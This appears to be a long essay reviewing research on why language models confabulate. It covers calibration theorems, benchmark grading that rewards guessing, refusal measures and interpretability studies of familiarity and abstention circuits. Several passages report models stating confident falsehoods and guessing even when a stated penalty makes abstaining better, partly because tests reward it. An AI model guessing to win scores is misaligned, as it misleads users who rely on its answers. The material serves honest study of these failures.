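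Pre-training tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down slightly would reduce its training error, and training is a search for such improvements. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the training error would change under this rescaling.

They also extend the earlier bound to questions, and to training data that contains honest replies of "I don't know":

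error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is only approximately true. With δ at zero, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 18% for 100 million. The bound can't be raised much, because the paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate is at most slightly above the share of facts seen once.

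Some errors occur even when the question involves no rare facts and no evidence is missing. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3, although the word was in the question. The model receives the word as tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute this kind of error to a poor model of the task, which is a different fault from a prior that outweighs the input.

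### What the theorems assume

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original theorem defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training data could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia never contains would count as a hallucination. The theorem also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but a poor fit for dissertation titles, because a computer scientist's title is much more likely to mention algorithms than Roman pottery.

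They also challenge the emphasis on calibration. They argue that falsehoods are unavoidable because of innovation, their term for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Every hallucination is outside the training data, since that data contains no errors. Under the theorem's assumptions, a model that innovates will also hallucinate with high probability, because it can't distinguish true statements from false ones outside its data. Calibration matters only because it forces a model to innovate when much is missing from the data. A model can't avoid hallucinating by becoming badly calibrated if it keeps producing new statements.

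*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration (2025)* supports the theory in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucinations in some cases but made calibration worse. According to Das and Srivastava, hallucinations probably fell because the extra weight drew probability away from unseen statements, and the miscalibration itself did not help.

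The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Suppose people in the training text answer a question about a birthday nine times out of ten and say they don't know the tenth time. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a δ of 0.9 because it gives that response far more often than it appears in the text. The model is badly calibrated as an imitator of text, but it could still have perfectly calibrated beliefs about the date, with a probability of 1/365 on each day. Kalai and colleagues accordingly say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated as an imitator of text.

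### Marks for guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A guess at the stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

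A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank OpenAI's older o4-mini above GPT-5-thinking-mini, despite its many more wrong answers. In results that Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation, o4-mini answered 24% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is:

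p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so at 60% confidence the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 for answering and 0 for abstaining.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score for the stranger's birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.003 |
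| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | −2.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −8.97 |

The model's beliefs are the same in every row. Only the cost of an error changes, and with it the best reply.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models respond to such penalties. In February 2026 they gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions, with thresholds from 0 to 0.9 written into the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, as the exam account predicts, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

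A model's rate of guessing can change greatly while its evidence stays the same. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, declined 63.2% of the questions when it was given no scoring rule, but only 1.5% when it was told to make its best guess. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its errors from 20.8% to 76.7%. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were therefore wrong, which suggests that the model had been declining questions it was likely to get wrong.

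This is good evidence that the stakes affect guessing, but it doesn't show that grading made models guess in the first place. To show that, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. It's plausible that grading had this effect, since developers choose between models and training methods partly by their scores.

Changing the tests may also be hard. According to *Futurism's Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that companies have little economic reason to adopt the proposal. It could raise their costs a lot, and users who like confident answers might leave if a chatbot's answers often expressed uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

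### What post-training does to calibration

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions were an early sign that post-training can damage calibration. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but it became less so after reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Kalai and colleagues reproduce these results.

A model's confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice questions because one token contains the whole answer. For open questions, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probabilities of the separate tokens are a poor measure of its confidence in the city. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean "Paris", the model's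 confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all the pre-trained models, including ones with under a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered directly. More accurate models were no better calibrated. Kalai and colleagues make a related point with a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know", while one with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

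Nakkiran and colleagues explain this good calibration with the same kind of argument as the one about δ. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence there would reduce its training error. But it can make that correction only if it can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. They tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also better calibrated.

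Post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, training on example dialogues left calibration fairly good, but further training on people's preferences damaged it significantly. Rewarding correct answers can have a similar effect. Suppose a calibrated model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It will be right 46% of the time if it samples answers at those rates, and 60% of the time if it always gives the first answer. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, though it is still right only 60% of the time.

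Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration in mathematics, but it made pre-trained models underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when only a modest share of attempts produced it. The model could not predict its answer before working through the problem. Most chatbots are now post-trained and many reason at length, so the good calibration of pre-trained models is a poor guide to theirs.

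### What semantic entropy measures and misses

Semantic entropy, the detector that Farquhar and colleagues built for arbitrary answers, also groups sampled replies by meaning. It then measures how widely they spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) × log₂ p(m)

The sum runs over meanings m, and p(m) is the share of replies with that meaning. If every reply is Paris, the entropy is zero. With 365 equally likely birthdays, it is about 8.5 bits. Asking for the stranger's birthday ten times will usually produce ten different dates, so the detector should catch this kind of confabulation easily.

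An entropy check can't detect an error that the model repeats. If post-training has pushed nearly all the probability onto 3 July, the entropy will be close to zero and the date will almost certainly still be wrong. The check can also flag correct answers, for instance when a question has several of them, or on the mathematics problems where the right answer is only slightly more likely than the next one.

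Figures from Kalai and colleagues indicate how common repeated errors are. They used the crudest form of semantic entropy, having each model answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4, and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two random birthdays would match only once in 365 tries. Since about a third of the errors remained in three models and two thirds in the fourth, many of them can't have been random draws from a wide range of answers. The check also removed some correct answers, reducing Gemini's from 71% to 61%.

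### Measuring refusal

A model that refuses more often makes fewer errors, but it may just be more cautious about everything. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, tried to separate caution from self-knowledge. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of getting it wrong. They estimate it by running a test twice, first letting the model refuse questions and then making it answer the ones it refused.

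They tested 16 models on five sets of questions. Telling a model to be more or less cautious changed how often it refused but had much less effect on the index. The older scores that combine accuracy and refusal varied widely, in one case by up to 70%. Models with high accuracy often refused the wrong questions. A model's family predicted its index better than its size did. Refusals became less reliable when the model received a passage that lacked the answer.

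Pan and colleagues also found that the choice of confidence measure matters. On one model, Qwen3-32B, three ways of estimating confidence gave different results, and only the one based on repeated sampling revealed the overconfidence that the index had detected. Earlier studies they review found that confidence stated in words tends to be too high, while the frequency of an answer across samples is closer to its accuracy, at least in larger models. So a finding that a model "is calibrated" may apply to its samples but not to the confidence it states to the user, let alone to whether it declines to answer.

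Kalai and colleagues use two imaginary models to show that calibration error and confabulation are separate. One model always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence. It has no calibration error, but every answer is a confabulation if people ignore the stated confidence. The other also states 0% confidence but always answers correctly, so it never confabulates despite having the worst possible calibration error.

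### Confabulation with nothing misweighted

The birthday example is a problem for the fourth premise, or at least for its claim that models confabulate because they give the input too little weight. Let w be the weight on the evidence, here the wording of the question:

P(date | question) ∝ P(date) × P(question | date)^w

This question is equally likely to be asked whatever day the stranger was born, so the last term is the same for every date. Raising it to any power w leaves each date's probability at 1/365, so an error of precision can't have caused the false answer and correcting precision can't prevent it. The model confabulates because it picks one date from an uncertain distribution and states it as a fact. Choosing the most probable date instead of a random one wouldn't help, because all the dates are equally probable.

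In simulations of human hallucination, by contrast, the hallucinations depend on precision. *Hallucinations both in and out of context* describes an agent that listens for the words of a song. Like the simulated listener of Benrimoh and colleagues, it hears a word in silence because it treats its hearing as too imprecise for the silence to correct its expectation. When a language model is asked only for someone's birthday, the prompt contains no comparable evidence that could correct a wrong answer.

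A defender of the comparison can reply that brains also turn uncertain distributions into definite results. For example, people see a drawing of a wire cube in only one orientation at a time. If the brain picks that orientation by sampling from the posterior, then perception also involves drawing a definite answer from an uncertain distribution, and the birthday example fits the comparison.

This reply has some merit, because brains and models may share the step it describes. But both orientations of the cube fit the lines on the page, while nothing in the question supports 3 July. When the evidence leaves hundreds of possibilities open, people don't usually perceive one of them. For example, when someone hears an unfamiliar name, a birthday doesn't come to mind as vividly as something they perceive. A person who sees the cube from above can also still say that it might be drawn from below,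 so settling on a percept doesn't commit anyone to asserting it.

The reply also changes the theory. If the fault lies in settling on one answer, precision weighting no longer explains the confabulation, though predictive processing relied on it to explain why the prior outweighs the input. The defender could instead use the other half of the fourth premise and say that the input is missing, because nobody supplied a record of the birthday. That is true in a broad sense, but without evidence the update rule leaves the model with its prior, which here is spread evenly over the year, and does not select a date from it.

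Active inference offers a better reply, since it treats speaking as an action that an agent chooses partly for its expected outcome. An agent that prefers to seem knowledgeable may name a date even if it represents its own uncertainty perfectly. This could well be right, but it explains the false answer by the agent's preferences, much as the exam account already does. Active inference would add something only if it predicted when a model guesses despite a penalty that makes abstaining the better choice, as all four models did at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

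## Answering despite internal signs of ignorance

When a model guesses despite a penalty, either it has no internal signal that it lacks the answer, or it has one that fails to stop the guess. The difference matters for the comparison with brains. Giving more weight to a question about a stranger's birthday can't help, but a defender of predictive processing can apply precision to the model's stored knowledge instead. If the network overestimates the reliability of what it has stored about the person, the false birthday is an error of precision. If it estimates that reliability correctly and the model still names a date, the error lies in the decision to answer.

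### Reading and altering a network's activity

While a transformer runs, researchers can save the list of numbers that represents each token at each layer. The simplest way to read these lists is with a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts a label for each question, such as whether the model answered it correctly. Researchers fit the probe on many labeled questions. If it also predicts well on new questions, the lists contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information.

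A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features. One such network uses 50 of its 32,768 features for each list. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. One feature might respond to city names and another to apologies.

To test whether a feature affects behaviour, they add its pattern to the list and let the model continue:

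new list = old list + α × pattern

This is called steering, and α sets its strength. A negative α weakens the feature. A large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, so careful researchers also test random patterns of the same size.

### Familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied these methods to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mainly on known names of all four kinds, and another mainly on unknown ones. For example, the first was active on the film "12 Angry Men" and the second on "20 Angry Men", which doesn't exist.

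Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented a birth date for a player who doesn't exist. Both changes were large, with about twice the magnitude of the activations they altered.

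The autoencoders learned their features from the model before post-training, yet those features affected refusals afterwards. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused a distinction the model had already learned.

Pre-training alone seems to teach models to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material, but not to act on that distinction. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model entirely on Classical Chinese and measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, on descriptions of historical events. Perplexity averaged 2.4 times as high for invented events as for real ones. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error on the input, although the researchers computed it from outside the model. The model's expressions of doubt did not increase with perplexity and were, if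 anything, more common on familiar questions, perhaps because officials in the old texts often profess ignorance before giving a detailed answer. Six of the eight pre-trained models they tested distinguished real from invented history, but none learned to express doubt accordingly.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that post-training made Claude 3.5 Haiku decline to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active for any question, and "known entity" features suppress it. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan's sport because the basketball player's name activates the known-entity features. It declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name that doesn't activate them. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

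The same thing can happen naturally when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had activated several of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's did. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

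The Karpathy error is probably the best case for a precision account. Familiarity is a sensible guide to reliability, since a model usually has facts about names it has often encountered, but familiarity was misleading here. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name feature reduces later heads' attention to the name when they retrieve facts about it. This signal makes the network draw less on its stored knowledge when that knowledge is poor, which is close to the role of precision in predictive processing.

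But recognising a name is different from estimating whether a particular fact about it is right. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models on famous, obscure and invented names. A probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet the smallest model gave entirely correct answers about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for only 19. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 6 and 33. A typical mistake was to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won.

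The models also gave 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people. They declined twice and hedged once. So although the familiarity signal was excellent, it had almost no effect on whether these models answered.

Newer models still say they recognise made-up names. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna said they recognised 14% to 20% of a set of such names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 said it recognised about 5%. These figures come from the models' replies, so they can't show whether the internal signal was wrong or was right but didn't affect the reply.

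### Early pushes and late corrections

A model can answer too many questions because it is poor at telling which ones it can answer, or because it answers on too little evidence. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a tone in noise, separates these causes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that must decide whether to act. On one test of when to use a tool, two models scored 65% and 64%, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, whether or not it was needed.

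For a model that can answer or decline, the measures are:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of answerable questions that the model answers, and F is the share of unanswerable ones that it answers. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive c means the model declines to answer too often, and a negative c means it answers too readily.

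Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights decide whether to answer or refuse. Their three benchmarks included questions with no definitive answer, passages that lacked the answer, and multi-step problems with a supporting document removed. Just before a model's first word, they subtracted the score of the most likely token to begin a refusal from that of the most likely token to begin an answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer or refuse.

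The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Its mean AUROC was 0.81, so it was higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and on the small network in each layer. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them closed. The parts that mattered, typically about 5% of the total, were those whose gates did not move in the direction they were pushed. Parts that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers, and parts that favoured declining in later ones. When a model answered a question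 it should have declined, the tendency to answer had built up through most of the network and the late correction was too small to reverse it.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. But their models also declined 32% of the answerable questions, so they don't seem to be generally biased toward answering. The table gives the average rates they report on held-out questions, and the sensitivity and criterion that follow from them. "Amplified" means the researchers multiplied the output of the relevant parts by up to three.

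| Condition | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.0% | 29.6% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Answering parts amplified | 79.0% | 41.8% | 1.01 | −0.30 |
| Declining parts amplified | 58.5% | 19.7% | 1.07 | 0.32 |

The unchanged models have an almost neutral criterion, and their main problem is low sensitivity. Amplifying either set of parts mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other.

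The network contains better information than its output reflects. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network on the individual contributions of these parts rather than only their sum, which raised accuracy from 69% to 81%. Most of the gain came from fewer wrong refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The reported accuracies imply that the share of unanswerable questions that still got an answer fell much less, from 29.6% to roughly a quarter.

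The parts also don't divide cleanly into answering and declining. When the researchers removed the answering parts, the models answered more often and became much worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. These early parts therefore seem to supply much of the evidence as well as a push towards answering.

The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false dissertation title given when the model lacks the real one.

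### What the question gives away

A probe can appear to detect a model's ignorance when it is only detecting features of the question. For example, if a test mixes easy old facts with events from after the training data ends, a probe can score well by picking out the questions that mention a recent year.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) controls for this with a test called ConfabQA. Its 784 questions cover well-known facts, obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and events after the data ended. The paper tests three small models and compares each probe with predictors that used only the question's wording, length, subject or difficulty category.

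Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions name a year. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, though it answered 156 of them wrongly. It seems to have learned to refuse mainly when a question mentions a date, rather than when it doesn't know the answer.

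The date doesn't explain everything, since Qwen also gave wrong answers to many of the later questions. The probe beat the best question-based predictor by 7.4 percentage points at predicting whether Qwen would decline or confabulate. The advantage was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Predicting whether an answer would be correct was much harder. On ConfabQA, using Qwen's internal activity improved on predictions from the question alone by at most about three points, which was also within the noise.

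Kazei then steered Qwen towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly. Nearly all the new replies began with a refusal phrase, but only about 30% were refusals. The rest opened with words such as "As of" and then gave an answer. Forcing Qwen to start with those words, without changing its internal activity, had much the same effect. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into confabulations but left 93% of correct answers correct. The direction Kazei found therefore controls how a reply opens and has little to do with whether Qwen knows the fact.

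Qwen answers by default and refuses only as an exception, the reverse of what Anthropic found in Claude. Llama declined 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suggests that post-training determines the default. If so, a misfiring familiarity signal can't explain all confabulation, because some models don't need such a signal to suppress a refusal before they answer.

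### Errors that look like knowledge

The internal signals discussed so far mostly indicate whether a name is familiar or a question has an answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such signals show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. For example, a model may state that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, rather than Honolulu, because it recalls a real association between his name and Chicago, which often occur together.

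Researchers asked two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to complete 12,293 factual statements. Whenever a model was wrong, they blocked the attention from later tokens to the person or thing the statement was about and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change exceeded the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated, as when a model guesses a birthplace for somebody it has no information about.

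In LLaMA, five methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Training the model to decline questions was also harder for associated errors. After training on questions that led to unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions of that kind, compared with only 33% when the training and test questions both led to associated errors.

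Associated errors made up about 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but nearly 30% for the most popular subjects. People are likely to ask about these subjects most, so associated errors, which are the hardest to detect, may make up more than 16% of errors in ordinary use.

A model can also have the right information and fail to retrieve it. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. For papers with no more than two citations, the model almost never recalled the authors correctly. But it scored 79%, corrected for guessing, when it had to pick them from several options. That score fell under harder controls but stayed well above chance. So a sense of familiarity with an obscure paper may be justified, and a signal that the information is stored may be correct, even when the model invents the authors.

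### A misjudged source or a decision to speak

On the precision reading, the model answers confidently because it gives its stored associations too much weight, treating familiarity as knowledge. This fits the examples of Karpathy's supposed paper and Obama's supposed birthplace well. In both cases, the name activated something real, which the model treated as stronger evidence than it was.

The other reading is that the model answers despite having a usable internal sign of ignorance. The Polish models are the clearest example. On this reading, they would differ from Schnider's patients, who seem to have lost the signal that a memory does not belong to the present. This reading also fits the exam account.

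A wrong estimate of reliability and a bias towards speaking don't explain all the results. The associated errors showed little sign of a mistake to act on. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the criterion was neutral, but useful information inside the network failed to reach the output.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a model's confidence from the rule that turns confidence into a decision in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second much better than question difficulty did. Steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced its abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%. The researchers attribute about 67% of the effect to changed confidence and 26% to a changed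 decision rule.

This is good evidence that some models act on an internal signal of confidence. The split between 67% and 26% is less convincing, because the measure of changed confidence includes the probability of choosing the abstain option. That probability is very close to the decision it is supposed to explain. The steering pattern has the same problem, because the researchers built it from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining.

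A better experiment would control what the model has learned. Researchers could train a model on documents about invented people, separately varying how often each name appears and whether the documents include that person's birthday. They would then ask the model for the birthdays, varying the stated penalty for a wrong answer.

The important cases are the people whose names appear often but whose birthdays never do. If the model mistakes familiarity for knowledge, it should confabulate more about them than about people with rare names, and its internal activity should look much the same as it does for people whose birthdays it has learned. If the fault instead lies in the decision to answer, a probe should easily separate the people whose birthdays the model has learned from the rest, yet the model should still name dates for both groups. Raising the penalty should then mostly shift the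 model's criterion. Dong and colleagues produced such a shift by steering models that were deciding whether to act, and sensitivity stayed about the same.

The experiment would still need to show that a familiarity feature acts as precision, because a feature that affects refusals could merely control whether the model answers. The researchers could teach the model a birthday, give it a document that states a different one, and strengthen the known-name feature. If the feature estimates how reliable stored knowledge is, the model should choose the learned date more often as the feature is strengthened. If it only controls whether the model answers, the model should decline less often but choose between the two dates as before. The researchers would need to run this test on several model families, since Qwen and Claude appear to have opposite defaults.

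## Feedback from action, tools and the model's own output

So far, the "control" in controlled hallucination has come from input that arrives without the perceiver doing anything, such as a dog's bark or a document. In active inference, animals also act to get input. The woman who thinks the dog is 20 metres away can walk to the fence and find out whether she is right. If such checks keep perception accurate, a system that never acts would lack them and might confabulate even if it weighted its input perfectly.

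### Learning by acting

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Clark and Friston, make the best-known version of this argument in *Generating meaning* (2024). They accept that brains and generative AI both use generative models, but argue that the two acquire them differently. An animal's model has to predict and control what its own actions will do to its senses, so acting constantly tests it. Generative AI learns passively, without such tests, which they consider essential to genuine understanding. In the paper's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), they suggest that future systems could learn what they can do with things before, or instead of, being trained passively.

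*Shared worlds, shared minds* points out that an action, such as an eye movement, typically precedes every sensation. In *Active inference goes to school*, Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024) give an example of what acting can teach. Three-month-old infants can't grasp objects well and don't understand other people's goal-directed actions. But once they have handled toys using Velcro mittens, they recognise the same actions when an experimenter in similar mittens performs them.

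In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) call training "passive" when someone other than the learner selects the data. They add that AI systems usually learn language first and then link sensory input to it, while children build language on what they have learned by acting. But they concede that nobody knows whether passive training has fundamental limits. Active and passive learners might end up with similar representations of some things, such as space.

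These papers are about understanding, and none of them measures whether acting reduces false statements. People also learn most public facts, such as Einstein's birthday, without acting on the world, yet most people will say "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday. If action helps people admit ignorance, it must do so indirectly, perhaps by teaching them how often their guesses are wrong.

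### A gap that tools have narrowed

Kulveit and colleagues, who compared training text to the senses, reply that passivity is mostly a matter of degree. A language model's output already affects the world when people publish it, carry out its plans, feed it to other software or pick up ideas from it. The models of 2023 mostly lacked a way to perceive the results, since a new generation came out only about once a year. The paper describes three feedback loops that could provide this, from loosest to tightest: a model's published text ends up in the next model's training data, developers train on its conversations with users, or the model learns continuously while in use. It predicts that developers would want a tighter loop for commercial reasons.

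Rao and colleagues are more cautious about calling output "action". They write that current models don't use actions in the formal sense used in neuroscience, although one can treat each token, or a special control token, as a pseudo-action. Without pressing an object gently and feeling it give way, a model learns the meaning of "soft" only through the word's associations with other words.

Many models now work as agents. The model writes a search query or code, a program runs it, and the result enters the context before the model continues. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed with a minimal, vision-only set-up, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. In such a game, the model gets visual feedback on each move.

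In a training method called Search-R1, the model chooses its own search queries and receives a reward when its final answer is right. Its choices therefore determine some of the data it learns from, so this stage of training is partly active even by the 2026 definition. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge such interactive stages but note that they are usually much shorter than pre-training.

So Kulveit and colleagues were right that the gap could narrow, though tools used within a single conversation have narrowed it more than their paper's first route, in which published output returns as training data. One remaining difference is the split between training and use. According to *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a forum post with a similar thesis, work on predictive processing usually assumes one continuous loop instead. If feedback shows that a software function doesn't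 exist, a deployed language model, whose weights are normally fixed, can use that correction only while some record of it stays in the context.

### When a guess counts as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong when a model acts without enough outside feedback. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, which leave out what the expert was told.

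The model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. The probability that this box holds the prize is one half, but the model predicts with certainty that it does, because every opened box in its training data held the prize.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew its location. The model's own choice is no evidence at all, but the model treats both in the same way. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two ways of updating are:

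treating the action as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

treating it as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) means that the model itself took action a without knowing θ. The second rule drops the term P(a | θ), so the model learns from the result of its action but not from having chosen it.

A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Under the second rule, the probability that machine 3 is the best correctly falls from 20% to about 8%. Under the first rule it rises to 33%, because the rule treats the model's own choice of machine 3 as evidence that it is the best, and this outweighs the loss. The paper shows three runs of 20 rounds with each rule. The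 model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs with the first rule, but ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three with the second.

Ortega and colleagues compare their solution to the copies of motor commands that the brain sends to its sensory areas. These copies may explain why people can't tickle themselves. The calculation also resembles circular inference, an account that attributes psychosis to counting the same evidence repeatedly. This parallel is closer than most because both accounts specify what the system wrongly counts.

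Chat models already have markers that show which words are their own, but they also have to learn to update differently on those words. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model predicts an expert's next action, takes its own action, and then sees what the expert would have done. The expert must know the hidden facts and be available during training. A fixed collection of web text can't replace the expert, because it records what people wrote but not what they would have written after the model's mistake.

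The problem applies to language because people who write down a birthday have usually looked it up or already known it, so a plainly stated date in the training text is good evidence that the date is right. A model that imitates these writers can state a date just as plainly without having looked anything up. For the same reason, the loosest of the routes that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a poor source of control. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that relearns from its own published text will only confirm its errors.

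The two rules no longer differ when the model can see the otherwise hidden fact. If it can see where the prize is, its own choice adds no information about the location under either rule. A clear document in the context should therefore both supply an answer and prevent the model from treating its own guess as evidence.

### The padlock game

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a small transformer. They made up a game in which a padlock opens when all 15 of its switches match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The first ten settings in the code are the same in every game, but the last five change each time.

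The researchers trained the model on games played by experts who knew the whole code. The experts flipped only the switches that were wrong, so they never needed more than 15 moves. From these games the model could learn the first ten settings but not the last five. It could also learn that whenever a player flips one of the last five switches, the new position is right.

When the model played, it had to guess those five. It flipped some switches and expected the lock to open, as if it had known the code. A sensible player would try one combination after another and expect most to fail. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's predicted chance of success was from the true chance, and got 1.386. A player who is certain of success when the real chance is one in four would get the same figure.

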